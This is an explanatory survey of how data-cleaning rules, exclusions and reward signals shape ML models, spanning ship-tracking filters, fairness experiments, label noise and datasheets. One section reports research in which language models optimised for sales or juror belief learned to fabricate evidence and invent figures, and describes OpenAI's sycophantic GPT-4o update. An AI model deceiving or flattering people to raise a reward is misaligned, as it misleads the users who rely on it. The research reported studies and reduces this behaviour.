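The method for flagging interference misses position shifts under 5 km and episodes shorter than half an hour, and it excludes interference that affects only one ship. With most changes to its settings, the areas that dropped out of the results had 12 or fewer affected ships, so it is most likely to miss interference in quiet waters.

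Analysts can clean vessel tracks and still keep a record of the odd messages. The Baltic study left implausible messages out of its main analysis, then repeated the whole analysis on them, because some might have come from separate ships sharing an identity number. The same messages could also be used to search for spoofing.

None of these studies measured whether deleting the jumps makes anyone less safe. That risk is inferred from the findings that common filters remove the signs of spoofing and that spoofing has probably contributed to accidents. A direct test would train one collision-risk model on filtered tracks and another on flagged tracks, then compare the two models on ships in the Black Sea or near Hormuz. It would also have to cover live use, because a speed-limit filter needs only the ship's messages and a monitoring system can apply it as they arrive. A spoofed ship could then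 vanish from the screen for several minutes and reappear in the wrong place.

Keeping the evidence for such a test would be cheap. In the Baltic study, the speed and acceleration rules removed only 0.4% of messages.

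## Experiments that isolate the effect of cleaning rules

The ship-tracking studies did not compare models trained with and without a cleaning step, but other researchers have, using public datasets about income, credit, health and crime. They usually test whether the step changes how well a model serves different groups of people, such as women and men, which is a narrower question than whether cleaning removes dangerous cases.

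Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues trained and tested 26,400 models in this way for *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (2024).

### Three kinds of repair

Two of the five datasets come from US census records, and the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the two credit datasets, they predict whether a person is creditworthy. The fifth contains patients' measurements, and the models predict heart disease as a guide to who should get priority for care. In all five datasets, the positive prediction is the one that benefits the person.

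Guha and colleagues tested three kinds of automatic repair:

- They filled in missing values with the column's mean, median or most common value, or with a constant meaning "missing". The comparison models trained only on complete rows.
- They replaced outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value. The comparison models trained on the original values.
- They flipped labels that a program called cleanlab flagged as probably wrong. The comparison models trained on the original labels.

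In the earlier notation, replacing outliers changes the inputs *g*(*X*), and flipping labels changes *Y′*. The missing-value test compares altering inputs with deleting rows (*K*). The outlier test keeps every person in the data but changes some of their numbers, whereas the rule in the van example deleted whole trips.

The team flagged outliers with three rules. For blood pressure readings with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 15, the three-standard-deviation rule flags readings below 85 or above 175. The interquartile-range rule, which the team tried as an alternative on the delivery trips, flags readings outside the middle half of the data by more than one and a half times its width. If a quarter of the same blood pressure readings are below 120 and a quarter are above 140, the middle half is 20 points wide, so this rule flags readings below 90 or above 170.

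An isolation forest checks whole rows for outliers. It picks a column at random, splits the rows at a random value, and repeats this until each row is alone. Unusual rows end up alone after few splits, so the method can catch odd combinations, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work history. Guha and colleagues set it to flag 1% of rows, so it would flag that share even if the data had no errors.

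The interquartile-range rule can fail badly on columns that are mostly zeros. If more than three-quarters of borrowers have never missed a payment, the first and third quartiles are both zero, so the interquartile range is zero too. The rule then flags everyone who has ever missed a payment as an outlier, and replacing those values with the median records them as never having missed one.

The team trained 100 models on different random splits of the data for each combination of dataset, model type and repair. They applied the same input repairs to the test data but never flipped a test label. They counted a change as an improvement or a deterioration only if it passed a strict statistical significance test.

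### Equal opportunity and predictive parity

Equal opportunity means that a model has the same recall for two groups. Among a lender's applicants who would repay, recall is the share the model approves. Predictive parity means that the model has the same precision for both groups, where precision is the share of approved applicants who would repay. Applicants care more about recall, because they don't want the lender to refuse them a loan they could repay, and lenders care more about precision.

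The two metrics can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, cleaning the data leaves the model's decisions about group A unchanged but makes it approve more people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B before cleaning | Group B after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay and approved | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Would default and approved | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 80% |
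| Precision | 80% | 75% | 67% |

The recall gap closes from 20 percentage points to zero, which improves equal opportunity, but the precision gap widens from 5 points to about 13, which worsens predictive parity.

### What the repairs did

Outlier repair gave the worst results. For groups defined by one attribute, such as sex, race or age, it worsened equal opportunity in 48.7% of cases, improved it in 3.7% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced accuracy in nearly half of all cases. The models with and without outlier repair were tested on the same people, so the fall in accuracy suggests that many of the replaced values contained useful information. Guha and colleagues blame the many records that the rules wrongly flagged. Repairs based on the interquartile-range rule harmed fairness most often, in 41.7% of cases, compared with 35% for the isolation forest and 28.3%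 for the three-standard-deviation rule.

The other two repairs had more mixed effects. The table shows the share of cases in which each metric improved or worsened, first comparing groups defined by one attribute, then groups defined by more than one, such as white men and Black women.

| Repair and metric | One attribute: improved | One attribute: worsened | Combined: improved | Combined: worsened |
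|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, equal opportunity | 14.8% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Missing values, predictive parity | 30.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Flipped labels, predictive parity | 33.3% | 47.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

When filling in missing values affected the recall gap between women and men, or between white people and everyone else, it usually widened the gap. For groups defined by two attributes at once, it narrowed the gap slightly more often than it widened it. But the two analyses cover different people, because the second leaves out anyone advantaged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other. It also leaves out one of the credit datasets, in which age is the only demographic attribute.

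Flipping suspect labels improved equal opportunity in 81% of cases for groups defined by a single attribute and in every case for groups defined by several. It also raised accuracy in more than 60% of cases. A lender judging the repair by recall would therefore keep it, but one judging it by precision might not.

These percentages count configurations of the experiment, not how much the gaps changed, and a small change can be statistically significant over 100 models. They also mix good and bad choices of repair. When Guha and colleagues grouped the results into 60 combinations of dataset, attribute, metric and type of error, they found at least one repair that did not harm fairness in 53 of them. At least one repair improved fairness in 30, and at least one improved both fairness and accuracy in 17. A team that tests several repairs can therefore usually avoid harming fairness, at least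 on the metric it has chosen.

Filling gaps in categorical data with a constant meaning "missing" improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for filling them with the most common value. In one of the census datasets, people under 18 have no occupation because the question does not apply to them. A constant lets the model learn this, while filling in the most common occupation gives them a job they do not have.

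Guha and colleagues also expected errors to be more common in records of disadvantaged groups. For missing values, this was true in four of six comparisons. For outliers, the result depended on the detection rule, and cleanlab usually flagged more labels in the advantaged group. Missing values are easy to detect, but nobody knows which of the flagged outliers and labels were errors. The detection methods may be better at finding mistakes in the records of the majority.

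### Why an earlier benchmark favoured cleaning

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) reported better results for the same three outlier rules. Across 560 experiments on four datasets, cleaning outliers improved model performance in 31% of cases, reduced it in 8% and made no significant difference in 61%. The full benchmark covered 14 datasets and did not measure fairness.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the two teams made their comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a model trained and tested on cleaned data with a model trained on raw data and tested on cleaned data, or trained on cleaned data and tested on raw data. The second model was always trained on one kind of data and tested on the other, which would lower its score even if cleaning had no value. Guha and colleagues compared raw data throughout with cleaned data throughout, which is closer to the choice a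 firm faces. The datasets also differed. Two of the four in the 2019 study were sensor recordings, where an extreme number is more likely to be a fault than it is in a person's financial record.

Guha's team built their experiments on the CleanML code and found a bug that sometimes randomly shuffled which results were matched to which cleaning methods. They fixed it in their own copy and reported it to Li and colleagues, who also corrected it. To check their own results, Guha's team ran all 26,400 evaluations twice and got the same results. The bug casts most doubt on the 2019 comparisons between methods, such as the finding that cleaning with the interquartile-range rule helped in 59% of cases and with the three-standard-deviation rule in only 8%.

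### Filling in gaps or deleting rows

Deleting incomplete rows seems the more dangerous way to handle missing values, because it removes people with gaps in their records. Biswas and Rajan (2021) found evidence for this in *Fair Preprocessing*. They collected 37 pipelines (sequences of preparation steps that end in a trained model), many from the data science site Kaggle. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the changed predictions favoured one group.

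Two pipelines for predicting who survived the *Titanic* deleted every row with a missing value, about a fifth of the data, which introduced bias between men and women. Two others filled in the missing values and were fairer. The dataset has only 891 passengers, and Biswas and Rajan note that their measurements on small datasets were unstable.

Merging categories also introduced bias in one pipeline, which replaced detailed levels of schooling in a census dataset with broad categories such as "dropout" and grouped ages into bands. Some other pipelines that reworked columns in the same dataset remained fair, so such changes are not always harmful.

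Biswas and Rajan found that an exclusion rule in a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida had almost no effect on fairness, changing every metric by less than 0.005. The rule dropped defendants whose arrest and screening were more than 30 days apart, and earlier research had shown that it removed proportionally more men than women. However, they describe race as the attribute they examined for this dataset, so the result may not show whether the rule affected men and women differently.

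More recent evidence on deletion suggests the opposite. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, took complete records from three datasets and removed values, setting the rate of missing data at 50%. They then either deleted incomplete rows or filled the gaps in one of three ways, and scored the resulting models on complete test data. Deleting rows gave the fairest results on average. Filling gaps with the most common value, or with values from the most similar records, gave the least fair results.

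The cause of the missing values made little difference, even when the disadvantaged group was more likely to have them. This agrees with the results of Guha and colleagues, whose comparison models also deleted incomplete rows from training. One possible reason is that the most common value in a column is usually the majority's, so filling gaps with it makes other people's records look more like the majority's than they are.

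Even so, deletion is not a safe default. Li and colleagues found that filling in gaps produced more accurate models than deletion in 49% of their experiments and less accurate ones in 24%. Bhatti and colleagues found that fairer models were less accurate in one of their three datasets. A firm that deletes incomplete rows in training must still decide how to handle new patients or applicants with incomplete records, which is why Guha and colleagues had to fill in the gaps in their test data.

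### Groups that researchers drop or merge

Fairness researchers make their own cleaning decisions before they measure anything. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers. Their main example is the COMPAS dataset, which covers Florida defendants scored by a US court risk score of the same name and records six racial categories.

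Of 69 papers that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race. Thirty-eight dropped defendants of some races, 20 merged races, and one kept the data as they were. Thirty-five papers kept only Black and white defendants. No paper that dropped or merged races kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate categories.

Researchers have practical reasons to leave small groups out. Many fairness methods were designed for two groups, and the data include too few Native American defendants to reliably estimate the model's error rate for them. But a paper that leaves people out doesn't show how the model treats them, and merging them into "other" can hide large differences, as merging batteries with ordinary parcels did.

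Simson and colleagues also tested whether preparation choices affect which model looks best. Nine papers had used a dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, preparing it in seven different ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. Some of this instability was to be expected, because the versions differ in whether they compare people by age, job or marital status, and a model can be fair on one of these and unfair on another.

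The findings cover academic research up to 2021, with a smaller check of papers from 2023. The study did not include interviews with people in industry, so it cannot show how often firms drop small groups, although firms do borrow methods that researchers tested on such data.

### Removing people and corrupting their labels

Leaving a group out of the training data may do less harm than expected. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data of several datasets but kept the group in the test data. They then measured the gap in recall between that group and the advantaged one. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points.

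| Dataset and group removed | None removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| NIH (chest images), women | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 |

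When the whole group was missing, the gap grew significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, those for women in the Adult data and women in the chest images. In the Adult data, keeping a fifth of the women prevented almost all of the increase.

The algebra at the start predicts the employment result if the missing people had roughly the same outcomes as similar people who remained. Ceccon and colleagues removed people by group, and otherwise at random, so their result eases concern about underrepresentation but provides little evidence about rules that depend on the outcome, such as the one that deleted the van breakdowns. The gap between groups can also stay stable while performance declines for both. In the chest images, recall fell slightly for men as well as for women.

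Ceccon and colleagues then left everyone in the data and marked some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, as happens when doctors miss an illness more often in one group of patients. The recall gap grew in every experiment as they changed more labels. It grew a lot in the Adult and chest-image data and less in the employment data.

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) also found that the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number. They tested 22 models on 15 datasets. When they flipped labels at random, the best models performed almost as well until half the labels were wrong. The accuracy of one method designed to tolerate errors fell from 85.4% to 84.3% when they flipped 30% to 40% of labels. They then flipped 30% of labels within one subgroup, usually in one direction. In a dataset on high blood pressure, for example, they marked some poor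 people who had the condition as healthy. Only about 7% of all labels changed, but the average AUC of one type of neural network fell by 4.4%.

Other models kept their overall performance but became much less fair. In a dataset on unemployment, the predictive parity gap of a simple neural network grew by 700%, although the gap may have been small to begin with. Even random errors sometimes made models less fair. In a dataset about colleges, flipping 30% of labels at random nearly doubled one model's gap between groups defined by veteran status.

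Wrong labels in business records are rarely random. For example, the German hospitals' sepsis codes missed more cases when the infection was pneumonia. The two experiments therefore support the concern about labels that arose in the health care cases more strongly than the concern about underrepresented groups.

### From public datasets to a firm's own records

Nobody knows the true values in the datasets that Guha and colleagues used. To check whether a flagged income was a mistake, they would have needed the person's bank records, but the publishers had removed the names. They could therefore measure how a repair affected the models, but not how many of its changes corrected errors. They also split the German Credit data by sex, although Simson and colleagues point out that its records do not reveal sex.

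Researchers who add errors to a dataset themselves know which values they changed, but they still have to treat the original data as correct. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their "unbiased" test sets are only random samples of the original records. In COMPAS, those records show who was arrested again, so they miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

The repairs in these studies were generic and automatic, and a firm can often do better with its own data. A delivery company can ask the driver whether a 300-minute trip was a breakdown, and a hospital can read the patient's chart. Firms also have staff who know what the columns mean. At CarCorp, for example, managers stopped a data scientist from deleting borrowers with high salaries. Careful cleaning by people who know the business may therefore do less harm than the repairs in these studies, but hurried cleaning by people who don't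 may do more. Firms that retrain their models every night have little time to look at flagged records.

The experiments also did not test the type of rule that caused most concern in the delivery example, such as removing the longest trips or the highest sales before training a model to predict trip length or sales. Their models predict yes or no, so there are no extreme outcomes to delete.

The figure of 48.7% is good evidence that a standard repair can cause unintended harm, and that the effect depends on the dataset, the rule and the metric. It is not the chance that outlier repair will harm a particular hospital's or lender's model, so a firm has to test each rule on its own data.

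### Rare cases inside a group average

Equal opportunity and predictive parity are measured by comparing averages over large groups, so they can miss harm to a few people. Suppose a hospital's test data include 1,000 men and 1,000 women who need urgent care, and the model finds 800 of each. It finds ten of those men and ten of those women only because their blood pressure is extremely high. If an outlier rule replaces their readings with the average, the model misses all 20 patients. It still finds 790 men and 790 women, so the equal opportunity difference stays at zero.

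After the repair, recall falls from 80% to 79% for both men and women, so the equal opportunity gap stays at zero. Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. A hospital that checked only these numbers would probably keep the rule. The fairness metric does not reflect the harm because the harm is equal for men and women.

Conversely, a repair may widen the gap between two groups by changing many borderline loan decisions without affecting anyone in danger. The results of Guha and colleagues are therefore weak evidence either way about edge cases, although they show that common rules often replace informative values.

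A team could adapt the same kind of experiment to look for edge cases that cleaning erased. Guha and colleagues' code defines each group by a simple condition, such as age above 25, and counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions within it. A hospital could use a condition such as "original blood pressure above 180" and compare the models on those patients alone. It would have to keep the original readings, and it may need to pool several years of records to get enough patients for a reliable count.

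## Language models trained on sales, votes and approval

The models in the cleaning experiments made predictions, whereas a language model writes text for customers. When a firm trains one on a business result such as a sale, its choice of result affects the wording of the messages.

### How a sale becomes a training signal

For any prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible replies and outputs one, selected partly at random. A firm usually starts with a general model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

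Suppose a shop uses a language model to write sales pitches and records which ones led to a purchase. The simplest way to use these records is to discard the pitches that failed and fine-tune the model on the rest. This is an exclusion rule applied to the model's own output, with *K* = 1 for a pitch that led to a sale. Training then pushes the probability of each pitch towards

P(pitch | product, *K* = 1) = P(pitch | product) × P(sale | pitch, product) / P(sale | product)

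Pitches that sell well become more common, whether or not they are true. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 5% of the pitches mention a feature the product doesn't have. These pitches sell to 8 customers in 100 and accurate ones to 4 in 100. Of the pitches that the shop keeps, 9.5% make this false claim. If the shop repeats the process and customers keep responding in the same way, the share reaches about 63% after five rounds, even though nobody at the shop asked for false claims.

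The other common method is reinforcement learning. The firm gives each reply a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward can be based on a sale, a click, a thumbs-up or a weighted mix of several signals. Each signal is a proxy, as medical costs are for illness, since a customer can regret a purchase.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens when a model competes for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

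OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each with a short biography. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two messages, and every character commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages that most characters preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

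The researchers compared each trained model's messages with the untrained model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, 2.6% |
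| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures: 5.7%, 7.2%; populist language: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures: 5.1%, 6.4%; populist language: 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures: 1.7%, 4.8%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures: 7.8%, 5.5%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was invented figures in Llama's posts. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model said the material was silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing that killed at least 78 people, it put the death toll at 80.

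The increases look larger in the paper's summary, which gives them as percentages of the original rate. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27 among the 1,024 test products. The 6.3% increase in sales reported alongside it came from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. Invented figures in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, which is much stronger evidence.

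The measures of harm are also rough. The disinformation check flags only numbers missing from the source, so it misses false claims without numbers. The populism check flags phrases such as "take back", which some voters would consider ordinary campaigning. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 examples of each kind of harm. The verdicts matched on 18 examples for every kind except encouraging unsafe acts, where they matched on 16.

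Results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place, training raised win rates again. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but the frequency of invented figures in speeches did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, so their results cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

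Simulated customers predicted what real people would choose. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. But like the simulated customers, the participants saw only the pitches and bought nothing. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. If a shop counted only sales that customers did not return, the training signal would reflect some of that disappointment. Like a lender with its outcome window, the shop would have to wait longer for a better label.

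### Rewarding a change of belief

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where false claims are easier to identify. Its 1,221 games come from an existing dataset based on criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trained model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of evidence. A larger model plays a juror. The prosecutor argues in three rounds, and the juror reports a probability of guilt after each one. A fabrication is a factual claim that is not on the list.

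The reward was

*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1*f*

where *μ*₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, *μ*₃ is the probability after the third round, and *f* is a score for using the right format. The reward does not depend on whether the argument is true or the defendant is guilty.

Training worked very well by this measure. Against a stubborn juror who started out 10% sure of guilt, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Qwen3-8B raised it by 37 points before training and 86 afterwards. After training, both models left the average juror about 96% sure of guilt.

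Wei and colleagues identified 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 as misaligned, including giving false information, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Training increased the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25% and the number of fabrications more than fourfold. Against the stubborn juror, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained model cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

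The prompt had told the model to be honest. A longer prompt that defined and banned all 11 strategies reduced their use by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. Sometimes the model identified the banned strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument anyway.

Honest persuasion could also have earned a high reward. In an analysis of 8,800 games, the strategies most strongly linked to a change in the juror's belief included distorting evidence and giving false information, but also some legitimate ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward did not favour the legitimate strategies.

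This experiment probably exaggerates how well fabrication works. The juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had little reason to question the surveillance video. A real juror would also hear from the defence. Shoppers fall between the two, because they can sometimes check a claim before buying. However, the trained models also fabricated more when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

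### Adding honesty to the reward

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that a language-model judge found in a game. Against the stubborn juror, the largest possible gain in belief is 0.9, so the penalty for three such strategies cancels it. They kept the longer prompt. In some runs, they first fine-tuned the model on 614 examples in which GPT-5.4-mini had argued without using any misaligned strategy.

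| Training | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Penalty, Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty and clean examples, Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Penalty and clean examples, Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Most of the reduction was in strategies that pressure the listener. Strategies that distort the facts, including fabrication, were harder to remove. Rewarding belief alone had raised persuasiveness by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so a firm that added such a penalty would probably give up some measured sales.

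Training the model to recognise fabrications didn't help. It learned to identify them almost perfectly, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror, set the penalties and measured the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to avoid what this judge detects. Doctoral students who reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, although seeing the verdicts first may have influenced the students. The results were similar with a different model as the juror, and with Qwen3-14B as the prosecutor.

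All of these models are small compared with the best commercial ones. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. The test shows that capable models can behave this way, but not that training on business results was the cause.

Another approach is to reward a model for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure the gap between the listener's beliefs and the facts, for example whether a house for sale has a garage. Models trained with a reward that discouraged deception were 77.6% less deceptive than other models trained to follow instructions. The method requires a record of the facts, which a shop has in its product descriptions but a firm selling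 general advice usually lacks.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that it had trained using a signal from real users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

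OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. An update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

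A small change in the weight given to user approval can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward, the frank reply earns more, 0.80 to 0.74. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering reply earns more, 0.78 to 0.70.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also gave positive results, based on their ratings, preferences and usage. Ratings were now part of the reward too, so this trial partly repeated the training signal, much as a test set cleaned by the same rules as the training data repeats the effects of the cleaning. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour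 was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but nobody checked whether the new reward still served that goal. Ratings are also selected labels, because they exist only when users choose to give them. Someone whose anger the model had fuelled may well have given it a thumbs-up at the time.

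OpenAI gave no figures and described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. El and Zou's experiment is better evidence of cause. OpenAI's account shows that a similar problem can get past a large company's tests and reach the public.

### Leaving hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately weakened a skill with an exclusion rule. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

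The model became steadily better at breaking into software as that training increased (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

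Moonshot then tested the exclusion rule directly by comparing versions trained with and without the material. In each task, the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to exploit the flaw to run its own code. Each version had three attempts per task. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%.

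*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores on the same test. Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, so leaving out the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement since that model. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, which puts it between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. By this measure, the exclusion kept Moonshot from releasing the open model best at hacking, which was roughly its stated aim, but the model it released is still good at hacking.

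The effect was probably small because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to attack. Deleting the asthma column from the pneumonia data would have had a similar weakness, since other columns hold related information, but nothing else in the delivery records could have made up for the deleted van breakdowns. An exclusion rule can therefore remove a rare event from a narrow model more completely than it removes a skill from a general one.

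A developer who wants a model to refuse requests for help with an attack also has to train it to do so, because leaving out the hacking material does not teach it to refuse. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are open, someone else could fine-tune it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

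## What datasheets ask for and what gets written down

Moonshot told users what kind of material it had left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and it measured the effect. Publishers of datasets and models seldom explain their cleaning in such detail, so outsiders often have to work out what was removed or relabelled. A datasheet is a structured document in which a dataset's creators explain how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what it is for. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021.

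### The questions about cleaning and labelling

The proposal is a list of questions in seven groups, covering a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. The group on cleaning and labelling has three main questions:

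- What preprocessing, cleaning or labelling did the creators do? The examples include grouping values into ranges, removing records and handling missing values.
- Did the creators keep the raw data as well, for instance "to support unanticipated future uses", and where can others find it?
- Is the software they used available?

The question of whether the raw data was kept matters most for edge cases, because nobody can test how a cleaning rule affected them without the original records.

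Questions in other groups are also relevant to cleaning. Creators should describe the label and any known errors, and say whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set. They should also mention anything about the cleaning that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm in later uses, and list tasks the data should not be used for.

The datasheet has no question about why the creators chose one label over another, or about how many records each exclusion rule removed. "We removed outliers" would be an acceptable answer to the question about cleaning. Gebru and colleagues do not regard their list as complete and expect people to adapt it. They also warn that a datasheet cannot prove that a dataset measures what its creators intended, although it may contain enough information to show that the dataset doesn't.

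### An entry for one exclusion rule

A more useful entry would cover each rule separately. The example below is for the invented delivery company, whose three-standard-deviation rule deleted ten breakdowns from 1,000 trips. The servicing details are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Delete trips longer than 115 minutes (three standard deviations above the mean of the raw data) |
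| Reason | Drivers sometimes forget to log off, which makes a trip look longer than it was |
| Number removed | 10 of 1,000 trips (1%) |
| What they were | All 10 match a breakdown in the repair log; none was a forgotten log-off |
| Where they came from | 7 of the 10 were in vans overdue for a service, which made 100 of the 1,000 trips |
| Who might be harmed | Customers waiting for urgent deliveries; drivers stranded without a spare van |
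| Do not use the cleaned data for | Promising arrival times; deciding how many spare vans to keep |
| Raw data | Kept in the trip archive, with the deleted trips marked |

In this case, writing the entry would expose a mistake, because the company meant the rule to remove forgotten log-offs but it removed none. The entry would also record that vans overdue for a service broke down on 7% of trips and other vans on about 0.3%, a difference missing from the cleaned data.

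A program could fill in the rule and the number of deleted records every time it ran. Someone would have to look up the ten trips to complete the rest, which would take perhaps an hour. If a rule deleted 10,000 trips, they would look up a random sample instead.

### Shorter, machine-readable and specialised formats

Other formats soon followed. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) lists nutrition labels, data statements, data cards and several more. Data cards come from Google, and Gebru and colleagues describe an early data card as a lightweight datasheet. *Data Cards* (2022), which sets out the fuller format, emphasises explanations and reasons that a reader could not infer from the data, which would include why an exclusion rule was chosen.

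Croissant, a machine-readable format that the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024, describes a dataset's files and columns in a standard way so that training tools can load them without custom code. An extension has fields for cleaning and labelling, but people still have to fill them in. The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, apply to health datasets and focus on which groups of patients are represented and which are missing. They come closer to addressing the concern about erased cases, but a cleaning rule that removed patients with unusual readings equally from every group would hardly change a table of age, sex and ethnicity.

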